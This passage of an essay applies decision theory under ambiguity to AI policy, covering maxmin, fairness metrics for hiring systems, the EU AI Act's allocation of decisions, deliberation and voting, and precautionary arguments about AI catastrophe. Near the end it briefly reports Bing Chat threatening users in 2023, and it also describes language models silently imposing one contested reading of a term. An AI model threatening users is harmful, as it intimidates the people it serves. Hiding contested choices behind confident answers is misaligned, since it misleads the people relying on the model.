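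The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve go further and treat unknown odds as a burden on the people exposed to them. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, explains their view with the example of Ann, a patient who will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a 50 per cent chance of curing her, and the other is so new that nobody knows how likely it is to work. Rowe and Voorhoeve think the unknown odds make Ann's prospects worse, so a doctor who cares about her has a moral reason to choose the familiar treatment.

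Jabarian objects that avoiding ambiguity can harm Ann. Suppose a treatment consists of two medicines, and its chance of success equals the chance of drawing two balls of the same colour from a two-colour urn, with the first ball replaced before the second draw. With an urn known to be half red, the chance is ½. With an urn whose share of red balls is an unknown *q*, the chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below ½ and is 0.58 if *q* is 0.7. A doctor who avoids the unknown urn at each draw gives Ann a chance that is no better and probably worse. This is a good objection to avoiding ambiguity one step at a time, but not to applying maxmin to the whole treatment, because the worst case is ½ with either urn.

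Jabarian's other objection applies more widely. If Ann would accept the unknown odds, it is hard to see why a cautious doctor should override her choice. A planner who imposes one attitude on a whole society does the same to many people, who may be cautious about some public decisions and willing to accept unknown odds in others.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* helps separate what an official can defend with evidence from what depends on attitude. The paper calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. An official can defend the first kind of choice to anyone who accepts the set and the utilities. For the second, she must also defend her caution. She might point out that the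 people exposed share it or that a legislature has asked for it, but her own dislike of unknown odds and her fear of blame are poor reasons.

### Two mistakes in arguments about AI policy

The two cases below are invented to illustrate mistakes that are easy to make, and do not describe anyone's published argument.

Suppose a city wants an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and many residents object. Estimates of how often it would wrongly refuse someone run from 1 to 9 per cent. An adviser says the residents are ambiguity averse and recommends a study to measure the error rate. But no measurement would address the residents' concerns if they object because claimants would suffer the errors while the city kept the savings, or because nobody asked them before the city bought the system.

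To test whether residents would still resist if everyone agreed on the odds, the adviser could ask whether they would accept the system with a known error rate of 5 per cent, the middle of the range. Those who would accept that but not an unknown rate between 1 and 9 per cent are behaving like people who prefer the urn with known contents. Those who reject both have another reason, and the adviser should ask whether a lower rate, a right of appeal or a vote would change their minds. The British dispute over facial recognition continued after researchers had measured the error rates, so unknown odds cannot have been its only cause.

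The residents also have to believe the odds, and if the only figure comes from the company selling the system, they may refuse because they suspect it chose a flattering test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this kind of strategic caution rational, and an independent assessor would do more to address it than another company study. The experiments also don't justify assuming ambiguity aversion in advance, since only slightly more than half of participants show it when they stand to gain, and many people prefer unknown odds when they face losses.

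Ambiguity aversion also doesn't always favour regulation. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit an AI system that finds security flaws in hospital software. Criminals might use it too, so permitting it is again worth between 0.8 and −3. If the hospitals are safe without the system, a ban is worth exactly 0, and maxmin recommends the ban. But if attackers may find the same flaws by other means, a ban also has unknown odds and might be worth anything from 0 to −5. Maxmin then recommends permitting the system, because −3 is a better worst case than −5.

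Maxmin now recommends permitting the system, since the worst case is −3 for permitting and −5 for banning. If each option's value can lie anywhere in its range regardless of the other's, minimax regret gives the same result, because the largest regret is 3 for permitting and 5.8 for banning. The regulator is as averse to ambiguity as before, but the recommendation changed because she stopped treating the ban as the known urn. A different range for the ban could reverse the recommendation again, so she needs to estimate the worst case for banning the system as carefully as the worst case for permitting it.

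## Deciding when interpretations and values are contested

The decision rules for unknown odds all assume an agreed utility for each outcome. Under governance ambiguity, there is no such agreement, so someone must first decide whose judgement counts. This problem keeps arising under the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to manage the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over what those rights entail.

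### Four values with rival readings

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines four of the values at stake: human dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good. It uses "normative ambiguity" to include any disagreement over the values, concepts and assumptions that belong in a risk assessment, so the term covers interpretative as well as normative ambiguity.

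Lawyers often explain dignity by the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for someone else's purposes. Software that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay bases its prediction on other people's records. On a strict reading, this violates her dignity because it treats her as an instance of a category. On a milder reading, it does so only if nobody can explain the decision to her or consider her circumstances. A Finnish equality tribunal came close to the strict reading in a case about automated credit decisions, when it found statistics about other people inadequate for judging one person's creditworthiness. Orwat and colleagues point out that nobody has yet worked out the idea of dignity far enough to give companies criteria for testing a system.

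Privacy can mean control over one's own data. Much of EU data protection law treats it that way, through rights to be informed, to consent and to have data erased. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also tied it to the free development of personality, because people who can't tell what others will do with their data may hold back from speaking or taking part in politics. The usual technical measures are much narrower than either idea. For example, *k*-anonymity requires each record in a data set to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. A company could meet that standard and still use what it learns to manipulate its customers.

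People disagree even about whom to compare when judging fairness. Most technical definitions compare groups, but anti-discrimination law also protects individuals from having a group's characteristics attributed to them. Which error matters more depends on the setting, since doctors usually worry most about missing a disease and criminal courts about convicting the innocent. The common good is even vaguer. It might include people's willingness to use digital services without fear of being profiled, or how a society distributes the gains and risks of automation. Orwat and colleagues note that the Act considers neither.

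### Who makes the choices under the AI Act

After settling on an interpretation, policymakers still have to decide how to measure it, how to combine harms to different rights, how to weigh those harms against benefits such as efficiency or security, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. In workplace safety, scientists can help set the acceptable level of risk by finding the dose at which a chemical starts to cause injury. AI researchers can identify what causes a system to discriminate, but they can't determine by experiment what rate of wrongful rejections from discrimination is acceptable.

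Orwat and colleagues are wary of quantifying any of this. They argue that a single score hides the judgements that went into it, and that tolerating an error rate implies that some people's rights may be overridden for the convenience of the rest. The first objection is sound. The second is weaker, because human officials and recruiters also make mistakes at some rate, whether or not anyone counts them. But it is still a good reason to ask whether to automate a decision at all before asking how accurate the software is. Orwat and colleagues fear that a focus on metrics will keep people from asking whether to automate.

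Their main concern is who decides. The Act spreads the choices widely:

| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which uses to ban or treat as high-risk | EU legislators, with the European Commission updating the high-risk list |
| Whether a listed system really poses a significant risk | the company that provides it, within Commission guidelines |
| What a right requires in practice, and which metric to use | private standards bodies, or providers and users where the standards leave it open |
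| How much remaining risk is acceptable | mostly the provider |
| When to correct or withdraw a system already on sale | national authorities |

When the Act was still a proposal, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, objected to leaving these judgements to companies. Courts and legislatures normally balance rights against each other and ask whether an interference is necessary, proportionate and in the public interest, whereas a company will balance other people's rights against its own profits. The final text met the objection only in part. It bans more practices than the proposal did, including some predictive policing, and requires certain organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights when they use a high-risk system. But it also lets companies decide whether a system on the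 high-risk list poses a significant risk.

The law changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, simplified paperwork for smaller companies and banned systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The core requirements stayed, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The criticism of who decides therefore still applies, although most of the decisions are not yet due. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

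One reason for the postponement was that the standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Orwat and colleagues had worried about standards of that type, because a company can follow every procedure without asking what error rate the people affected should have to bear.

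By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. This dispute is also partly about values, because it depends on how much burden on companies a given amount of protection justifies.

### Two hiring systems, two measures of fairness

Data alone can't determine which metric to use. Suppose, for example, that an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Everyone agrees on which applicants are qualified, and there are 60 in A and 30 in B. Two systems each shortlist 60 people, all qualified, so the systems are equally accurate.

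| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from A and from B | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted, A and B | 40% and 20% | 30% and 30% |
| Gap (demographic parity) | 20 points | 0 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted, A and B | 66.7% and 66.7% | 50% and 100% |
| Gap (equal opportunity) | 0 | 50 points |

System 2 is fairer by demographic parity, which compares the shares of all applicants, while System 1 is fairer by equal opportunity, which compares the shares of qualified applicants.

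A larger trial would not help, because with 20,000 applicants in the same proportions, every percentage in the table would stay the same. Better programming would not help either, as long as the system shortlists only qualified people. The share of a group that reaches the shortlist is then the share who are qualified multiplied by *t*, the chance that a qualified person gets through. Equal opportunity requires the same *t* for both groups, so the shortlisted shares are 0.6*t* for A and 0.3*t* for B. These are equal only if *t* is zero, which means nobody gets an interview.

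An employer who is willing to interview unqualified people can satisfy both measures. Adding 20 unqualified applicants from B to System 1's list raises B's share to 40 per cent and keeps the chances of qualified applicants equal. But the shortlist would then include 20 of the 70 unqualified applicants in B and none of the 40 in A, so a measure that also compares how often unqualified applicants are shortlisted would show a gap of 29 percentage points.

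People who accept every number in the table can still prefer different measures, often because they disagree about what an employer owes to applicants. Someone who thinks employers should reward qualifications, however people acquired them, has reason to choose System 1. Others have reason to choose System 2 if they think that B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools, and that employers should help correct this.

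### When a language model chooses without saying so

The example assumed that everyone agrees on who is qualified. Employers can now ask a language model to pick the most qualified candidate from a stack of CVs. "Qualified" could mean productive, easy to work with or able to lead. They may get back a name and a confident explanation, with no sign that the model applied only one of several possible meanings.

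*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model produces only one, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue about its meaning. The model thereby resolves an interpretative ambiguity, and often a normative one, before anyone notices that there is something to decide.

People and institutions also routinely settle the meaning of words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, users tend to take a polished reply as final, and there is usually no way to appeal. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, and a yes-or-no answer hides that. An American judge,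 Kevin Newsom, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", the deciding question in an insurance dispute. The model gave an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

The same thing can happen while developers are training a model. Some have a model criticise its own answers against a written list of principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers had several models apply Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85 per cent of the scenarios. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects a range of defensible moral positions, and that unanimity might have been more troubling because it would have concealed them. We cannot tell from the figure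 alone which explanation is right, since models may also disagree because one of them has misread the scenario.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual case and leave measuring how often the harm occurs to later work. Some of their remedies are still easy to adopt. A model can offer several readings or ask which one the user means. One content moderation system has a model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, then sends cases with conflicting verdicts to the people who write the policy. This catches a model whose answer depends on the wording, but not one that applies the same contested meaning every time. An employer can guard against both by writing down two or three definitions of "qualified" and asking for a shortlist under each. If the shortlists contain the same names, the ambiguity doesn't affect that decision.

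### Why maxmin does not carry over

One could handle rival values in the same way as unknown probabilities, by scoring each option by its worst value to any party and choosing the option with the best score. In the earlier unequal-loss dispute, approving an AI system was worth 0.75 to a relaxed party and −4 to a worried one, and refusing was worth 0 to both. This rule would lead to refusal, because the worst value is −4 for approving and 0 for refusing.

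Maxmin expected utility suits a single person who is unsure which probabilities are right. If evidence rules out one of them, she can drop it and nobody has grounds to complain. But the relaxed and worried parties are people with a claim on the result, not two guesses about the same unknown quantity, so dropping one party's values from the set means ignoring that party.

The rule would also let whoever objects most decide every case, even against a thousand people who are not worried. Because nobody can check a stated utility against evidence, people would have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

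Applying maxmin across parties also raises a technical difficulty, because different people's utilities do not share a unit. Maxmin over probabilities avoids this by comparing figures from one utility function. Suppose one policy lowers the first party's utility by 2 and leaves the second party's unchanged, while another lowers the second party's utility by 3 and leaves the first party's unchanged. Maxmin selects the first policy, whose worst score is −2. But doubling all the first party's utilities would represent exactly the same preferences. The first policy's worst score would then be −4, and maxmin would select the second policy.

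One can still argue for giving priority to whoever would fare worst, as some moral philosophers do. But that is a view about how to share burdens, which other people may reject, and the arguments for caution when the odds are unknown do not support it.

### Deliberation among those affected

Deliberation is the IRGC's standard advice for governance ambiguity. In *Inclusive Risk Governance*, Renn and Schweizer (2008) argue for it on the grounds that a decision about risk needs knowledge of the consequences and standards for judging them, and no single group has all of either. They ask organisers to involve all the relevant groups, let them help frame the problem, give everyone a fair chance to speak, and connect the discussion to whoever will carry out the decision.

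In the hiring case, a discussion might reveal that supporters of each measure care most about something else, such as an explanation for rejected applicants. It might also produce a better option, or change people's minds when they hear from someone harmed by such a system.

Organisers need to know which of these they want. If they want to collect knowledge, they will invite people who have it, perhaps to an advisory committee. If they see participants as bargainers with fixed interests, they will look for a mediator. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a decision is legitimate only if everyone affected could consent to it in open argument. Organisers who agree will want participants to give reasons and be ready to change their views.

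Renn and Schweizer cite evidence that people in well-run processes begin to trust one another and the process itself, particularly in local disputes where they already know each other. Agreement is much harder to reach on a subject as complex as biodiversity, and national AI policy is probably more like biodiversity than a local dispute. People can also come to trust a process without changing their opinions. To find out whether a panel on AI had changed its members' values, the organisers could ask each member, before and after the discussion, for the highest probability of harm at which they would approve a system. They could put the same questions to similar people who had only read the briefing papers. If only the panel's members changed their answers, that would suggest the discussion had an effect, but it would not show that the wider public would accept the outcome.

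People may also keep quiet about what matters most to them. Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead (2013), in *Ambiguity and Therapy in Risk Management*, describe a planning meeting for a British street carnival attended by up to a million people. A local official set out the safety advantages of a smaller crowd, and a man close to the organisers objected. From long fieldwork behind the scenes, Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead concluded that he saw the crowd as a symbol of ethnic minorities' freedom to "reclaim the streets". Some participants thought the official was hiding hostility to the carnival behind a technical argument. These concerns hardly came up in the meetings, and someone who read only a transcript would have thought the disagreement was about crowd safety. Organisers of a panel on AI would do well to interview the members separately before they meet.

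Critics usually object that powerful interests will capture deliberation, that it takes too long and that ordinary people lack the expertise. Capture is a real danger, and Renn and Schweizer warn that particular interests may dominate and that some participants may gain if the process collapses. They therefore want someone to monitor it under rules that everyone has approved. But the alternative to deliberation is often worse. Orwat and colleagues make the same complaint about standards bodies, where some groups can afford to take part much more easily than others and the people affected often have no seat.

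The objection about delay is harder to answer, because Renn and Schweizer accept that each additional viewpoint makes agreement more difficult. It helps to set a deadline and decide in advance what will happen if the panel fails to agree. Leaving matters to specialists does not guarantee speed either, as the late European standards show.

Members of a panel on the hiring systems would judge which gap matters more. Specialists would supply the table, so the members would not need the expertise to calculate anything themselves. But whoever draws up the table also chooses the measures in it, so the panel should be able to ask for others.

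### Votes, sums and options that everyone can accept

A vote ends the argument, at least for a time, and voters can replace the people who made the decision. Orwat and colleagues prefer legislation to court rulings because a court has to wait for someone to sue, rules on one set of facts and may take years. In the 2026 ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, for example, legislators set the limit themselves instead of leaving companies to determine an acceptable level of risk.

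Votes don't measure how much people care. If five people share the relaxed party's values and one shares the worried party's, they approve the system by five votes to one, even though their utilities add up to 5 × 0.75 − 4 = −0.25. This is one reason constitutions protect some rights from majority vote.

When a group votes on three options two at a time, the order of the votes can determine the result. Suppose an employer's committee is choosing among System 1, System 2 and shortlisting by hand. One member prefers System 1, then System 2, then shortlisting by hand. Another prefers System 2, then shortlisting by hand, then System 1. The third prefers shortlisting by hand, then System 1, then System 2. System 1 beats System 2, System 2 beats shortlisting by hand, and shortlisting by hand beats System 1, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three by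 having the committee vote on the other two first, then putting the winner against the option they want.

Adding up utilities accounts for intensity and always produces a ranking. With six relaxed people instead of five, the total rises to 0.5 and the sum favours approval too. But the result again depends on the choice of unit, which is not a fact about the AI system. If an analyst rescales each person's utilities so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1, five relaxed people are enough to outweigh one worried person. Sums are easiest to defend when the harms already have a common measure, as lost money does, and hardest when someone regards the harm as a violation that no benefit can offset.

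Sometimes there is an option that nobody rejects. Suppose safeguards would reduce the benefit of the AI system from 1 to 0.6 and the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.005. The relaxed party puts the loss from harm at 5, so it values approval with safeguards at 0.6 − 0.025, or 0.575. The worried party puts the loss at 100, so it values the same option at 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1. Both prefer this option to refusal, so they can accept it without agreeing on the size of the loss. The relaxed party gives up a little, since it valued approval without safeguards at 0.75.

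The Dutch found an option of this kind for their coast. Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020), in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, recount that after a flood in 1916 the government closed off the Zuiderzee, which destroyed a valuable estuary and cut fishing villages off from the sea. After another flood in 1953, it began to close other inlets in the same way, but by then many people valued the environment more, and the plan for the Eastern Scheldt reached deadlock. The solution was a barrier with movable gates that close only when there is a danger of flooding, though it cost much more than a dam. The history suggests that a settlement between competing values may need reopening after a few decades.

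Where no such option exists, the winners may be able to compensate the losers. Renn and Schweizer point out that one standard economic test requires only that compensation be possible, not that anyone actually pay it. The losers have little reason to be satisfied with that, and someone who objects on grounds of dignity may refuse the money anyway. Requiring unanimity has a drawback too, because it gives a veto to anyone who is content with things as they are.

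For a public decision about AI, it therefore makes sense to start by deliberating to find an option that every party prefers to the present situation. If deliberation doesn't produce one, an accountable body should vote and keep a record of the discussion, so that the losing side can see how its reasons were considered.

### Sending a question to the wrong place

None of these methods helps if the disagreement is really about a fact. Suppose members of group B say the employer's qualification test underrates them, and the employer convenes a panel to discuss fairness. If everyone agrees on what good work is, a study could check the complaint, for example by hiring some people who failed the test and comparing their work with that of people who passed.

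Suppose the study finds that 60 people in B are qualified, as many as in A. Then System 1 shortlists 66.7 per cent of the qualified people in A and only 33.3 per cent of those in B, while System 2 shortlists half of each. System 2 is now better on both measures. A panel that met before the study might have spent months negotiating over a nonexistent conflict between the two measures.

The converse mistake is to accept the original figures and keep commissioning audits to learn which measure is correct. Taebi and colleagues warn that more research can even worsen a dispute over which value should prevail. Each new audit would give each side more figures for the measure it already preferred. Meanwhile, the employer would still be using one of the two systems without having defended that choice to anybody.

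## When ambiguity supports precaution

People who want to restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous often appeal to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two of its best-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and wanted whoever proposes a dangerous activity to bear the burden of proof. Neither text explains when it is rational to act without proof, and the best-known explanation starts from unknown probabilities.

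### From unknown odds to caution

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought they would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considered it an unusual rule that makes most sense when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
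- She cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. If nobody knows the odds, this seems right, because an extra $50 matters little to most people and being shot is unacceptable. But A might be better if it paid the $100 in all but one case in ten million and B almost always led to the slap. A might also be better for someone who needed the full $100 for life-saving medicine.

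Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible, since otherwise anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster. He thinks climate change qualifies because nobody can reliably forecast its costs, they may be catastrophic, and the world economy can afford to cut emissions. A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that no single principle captures people's intuitions about such cases and that the varied precautions navigators take match them better.

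### Two of the conditions are value judgements

Only the condition about reliable probabilities concerns probability ambiguity. People who agree on what the outcomes would be must still use their values to decide whether the gains are small enough to give up and whether the worst outcome is acceptable.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the other with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but it looks excessive if the figures are small sums of money, because the chooser gives up the chance to gain 5 more to avoid the risk of losing 1 more.

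Two people can therefore agree that nobody knows the odds and still disagree about whether to use maximin. Their disagreement is a case of normative ambiguity, and it weakens the argument for precaution that probability ambiguity supports. Showing that the odds are even less certain would not fix that weakness.

Gardiner accepts that disputes over precaution are often about whether his conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. Jonathan Aldred, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, takes the condition on gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. His reading makes the value judgement explicit, but people accept small risks of death every day for convenience.

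Rawls also imagined a person choosing for herself, but a regulator chooses for many people, who may value the gains very differently. A patient waiting for a new drug may care a great deal about benefits that a healthy person would happily forgo.

### What the world would give up by restricting AI

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, so AI arguably meets the condition on probabilities, and almost everyone finds human extinction unacceptable. The argument therefore depends largely on the gains.

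Some people who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, think the world would lose little by doing so. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable AI tools can help people more safely. Sunstein, by contrast, expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, leaves open whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

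This dispute is about both facts and values. Suppose a ten-year ban would delay treatments that save a million lives a year, so ten million more people would die. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the ban saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. Someone who expects controllable tools to save nine-tenths of those ten million people anyway would put the threshold at 0.0125 points, and evidence about the tools could show whether that expectation is right. The threshold would be far lower for someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, but no evidence about AI could settle whether to count them.

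If the ban completely removed the danger of extinction, maximin would recommend the ban however valuable the treatments were. Rawls and Gardiner therefore restrict the rule to cases where the gains matter little.

### Sunstein's four objections to maximin

Sunstein defends maximin for some decisions that regulators make under Knightian uncertainty. He considers four objections, starting with the one he finds weakest.

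The first objection is that the argument is trivial. If a society could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it would obviously pay. Sunstein agrees that real precautions are rarely so cheap. He therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much a regulator would lose by following maximin. The regulator can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. If a technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, she might reasonably permit it even though a ban has the better worst case.

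Economists also objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. She would turn down a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of something terrible, and accept an option certain to turn out badly. Sunstein replies that the odds are known in this example, whereas maximin is meant for cases where no odds are available. He concedes that the objection can work when the probability is known to fall within a very low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent. Maxmin expected utility largely avoids the problem because it takes the range into account.

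The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies this to officials, who can decline a bet but must choose a policy, since doing nothing is also a choice. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but that would not mean the dogs never face uncertainty. Phillips-Robins thinks the remedy for poor estimates is better estimates.

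We can also infer less from a choice than Friedman's argument requires. If a regulator maximises expected utility and approves a system with a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 20, we can infer only that she puts the probability of the loss below 0.05. She might think it is 0.04 or one in a million, and she might have no evidence for either.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range. He accepts this but thinks such uncertainty does arise in exotic cases. For example, he sees no basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

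He still would not apply maximin to every danger. A society facing twenty possible catastrophes with unknown odds could spend everything on the first and have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad harm that is 90 per cent likely.

Greg Bognar objects instead that maximin is redundant, because a regulator who treats all outcomes as equally likely and maximises expected utility will reach the same decisions in the cases where Gardiner's principle applies. Sunstein considers equal probabilities arbitrary. The probabilities also depend on how the regulator lists the outcomes. If she lists only "disaster" and "no disaster", disaster has a probability of one half, but if she divides disaster into three kinds, its total probability rises to three quarters.

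### Break-even analysis

When the uncertainty has bounds, a regulator may not need maximin or probabilities. In break-even analysis, she compares the cost of a measure with the whole range of its possible benefits. Sunstein imagines a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure is most likely, but she should adopt the regulation because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same method can count against restrictions. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, she should not ban it.

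Suppose instead that the lowest benefit of the regulation is $50 million. The range now includes the $100 million cost, so she needs some judgement about probability. If only the two ends of the range are possible and *q* is the probability of the higher benefit, the regulation breaks even in millions of dollars when 5,000*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 100, which makes *q* about 1 per cent. She can decide by judging whether *q* is above that, without estimating it precisely.

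Sunstein acknowledges that the method fails when both costs and benefits could range from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also requires people to accept the dollar figures. If they disagree about how much a breach of medical privacy matters, they may disagree about whether the lowest benefit is $150 million, and better estimates of how often breaches occur will not end that dispute.

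### Catastrophe on both sides

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle even for catastrophic risks. He wants American agencies to compare costs and benefits numerically, then support the result with a qualitative argument. AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity, so a rule against risking catastrophe could forbid both building it and banning it. Defenders reply that the principle covers only severe threats and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal, but this reply requires someone to compare those dangers.

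Phillips-Robins also argues that deciding which threats are credible enough requires probabilities. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with proposals to protect any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. Nobody can apply such a proposal with confidence without knowing whether an AI meets the threshold. Phillips-Robins's objection is weaker where there is a known mechanism or a precedent, because people can then call a threat credible without saying how likely it is.

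Some precise versions of the principle also conflict with other sensible rules. One version that Stewart examines rejects whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and rules out neither if the two are equally likely to. Suppose two AI policies each carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction and are otherwise the same, except that one is more likely to lead to a cure for cancer. This version does not let us rule out the other policy, although it is plainly worse. Stewart proves that the conflict remains even if people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or values. A defender could avoid this particular conflict by letting other considerations decide between equally dangerous options.

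Not knowing all the possible outcomes is a separate reason for precaution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a choice between a well-understood option and one whose consequences depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks makes the less understood option look better than it is. The paper adds a residual state for all undescribed outcomes and gives it a weight. If the weight is 0.1 and the less understood option's regret in that state could be 50, minimax regret favours the safe option unless the safe option's largest weighted regret in the described states exceeds 5. The regulator still has to choose the weight, and surprises from AI might include cures as well as disasters.

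### Precaution when the odds are known

Caution does not always depend on ambiguity. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. She thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives a formula for this attitude. A risk-avoidant person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but might multiply it by *p*² instead of its probability *p*. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system brings a benefit of 1 and has a 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20, so the possible results are 1 and −19. The expected utility is 0.2, which favours approval. Under Buchak's formula, the value is −19 + 0.96² × 20, or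 about −0.57, which favours refusal. If the benefit were 2, the value would be about 0.43, and the risk-avoidant person would approve. Unlike maximin, the formula takes account of the benefit lost by refusing.

Buchak argues that when we don't know other people's attitudes to risk, we should take a risk on their behalf only if all reasonable people would take it. This is a moral principle, and it would still apply if we had better evidence about the odds. Buchak also sees little hope that people will converge on one attitude to risk, so some will still oppose approval even after everyone agrees on the odds and the harm.

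### Who applies precaution to AI

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI, arguing that regulation has a better worst case than waiting until someone can measure the danger. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent, although the median in the large 2023 survey described earlier was 5 per cent. Tokson also grants that regulation might be unjustified if the lost benefits probably outweigh the harms. This is the condition on gains again, and Tokson does not argue in detail that AI meets it.

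Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely on law instead. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Such a duty would not by itself determine whether states should ban a technology, license it or require tests.

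*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. Howell argues that if nobody can foresee what generative AI will do, rules for managing risks in advance cannot prevent unforeseen harms, so governments should concentrate on insurance and redress. That approach is reasonable for harms that money can repair, but insurance could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

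### Waiting for more evidence

Many opponents of early regulation accept that AI could be dangerous but want evidence first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until people understand how much more risk AI poses than other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

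Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before or that companies choose to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on the incident. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful launches. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation. That is a reason to suspect industry's motives, but a demand for evidence can be right even when industry makes it.

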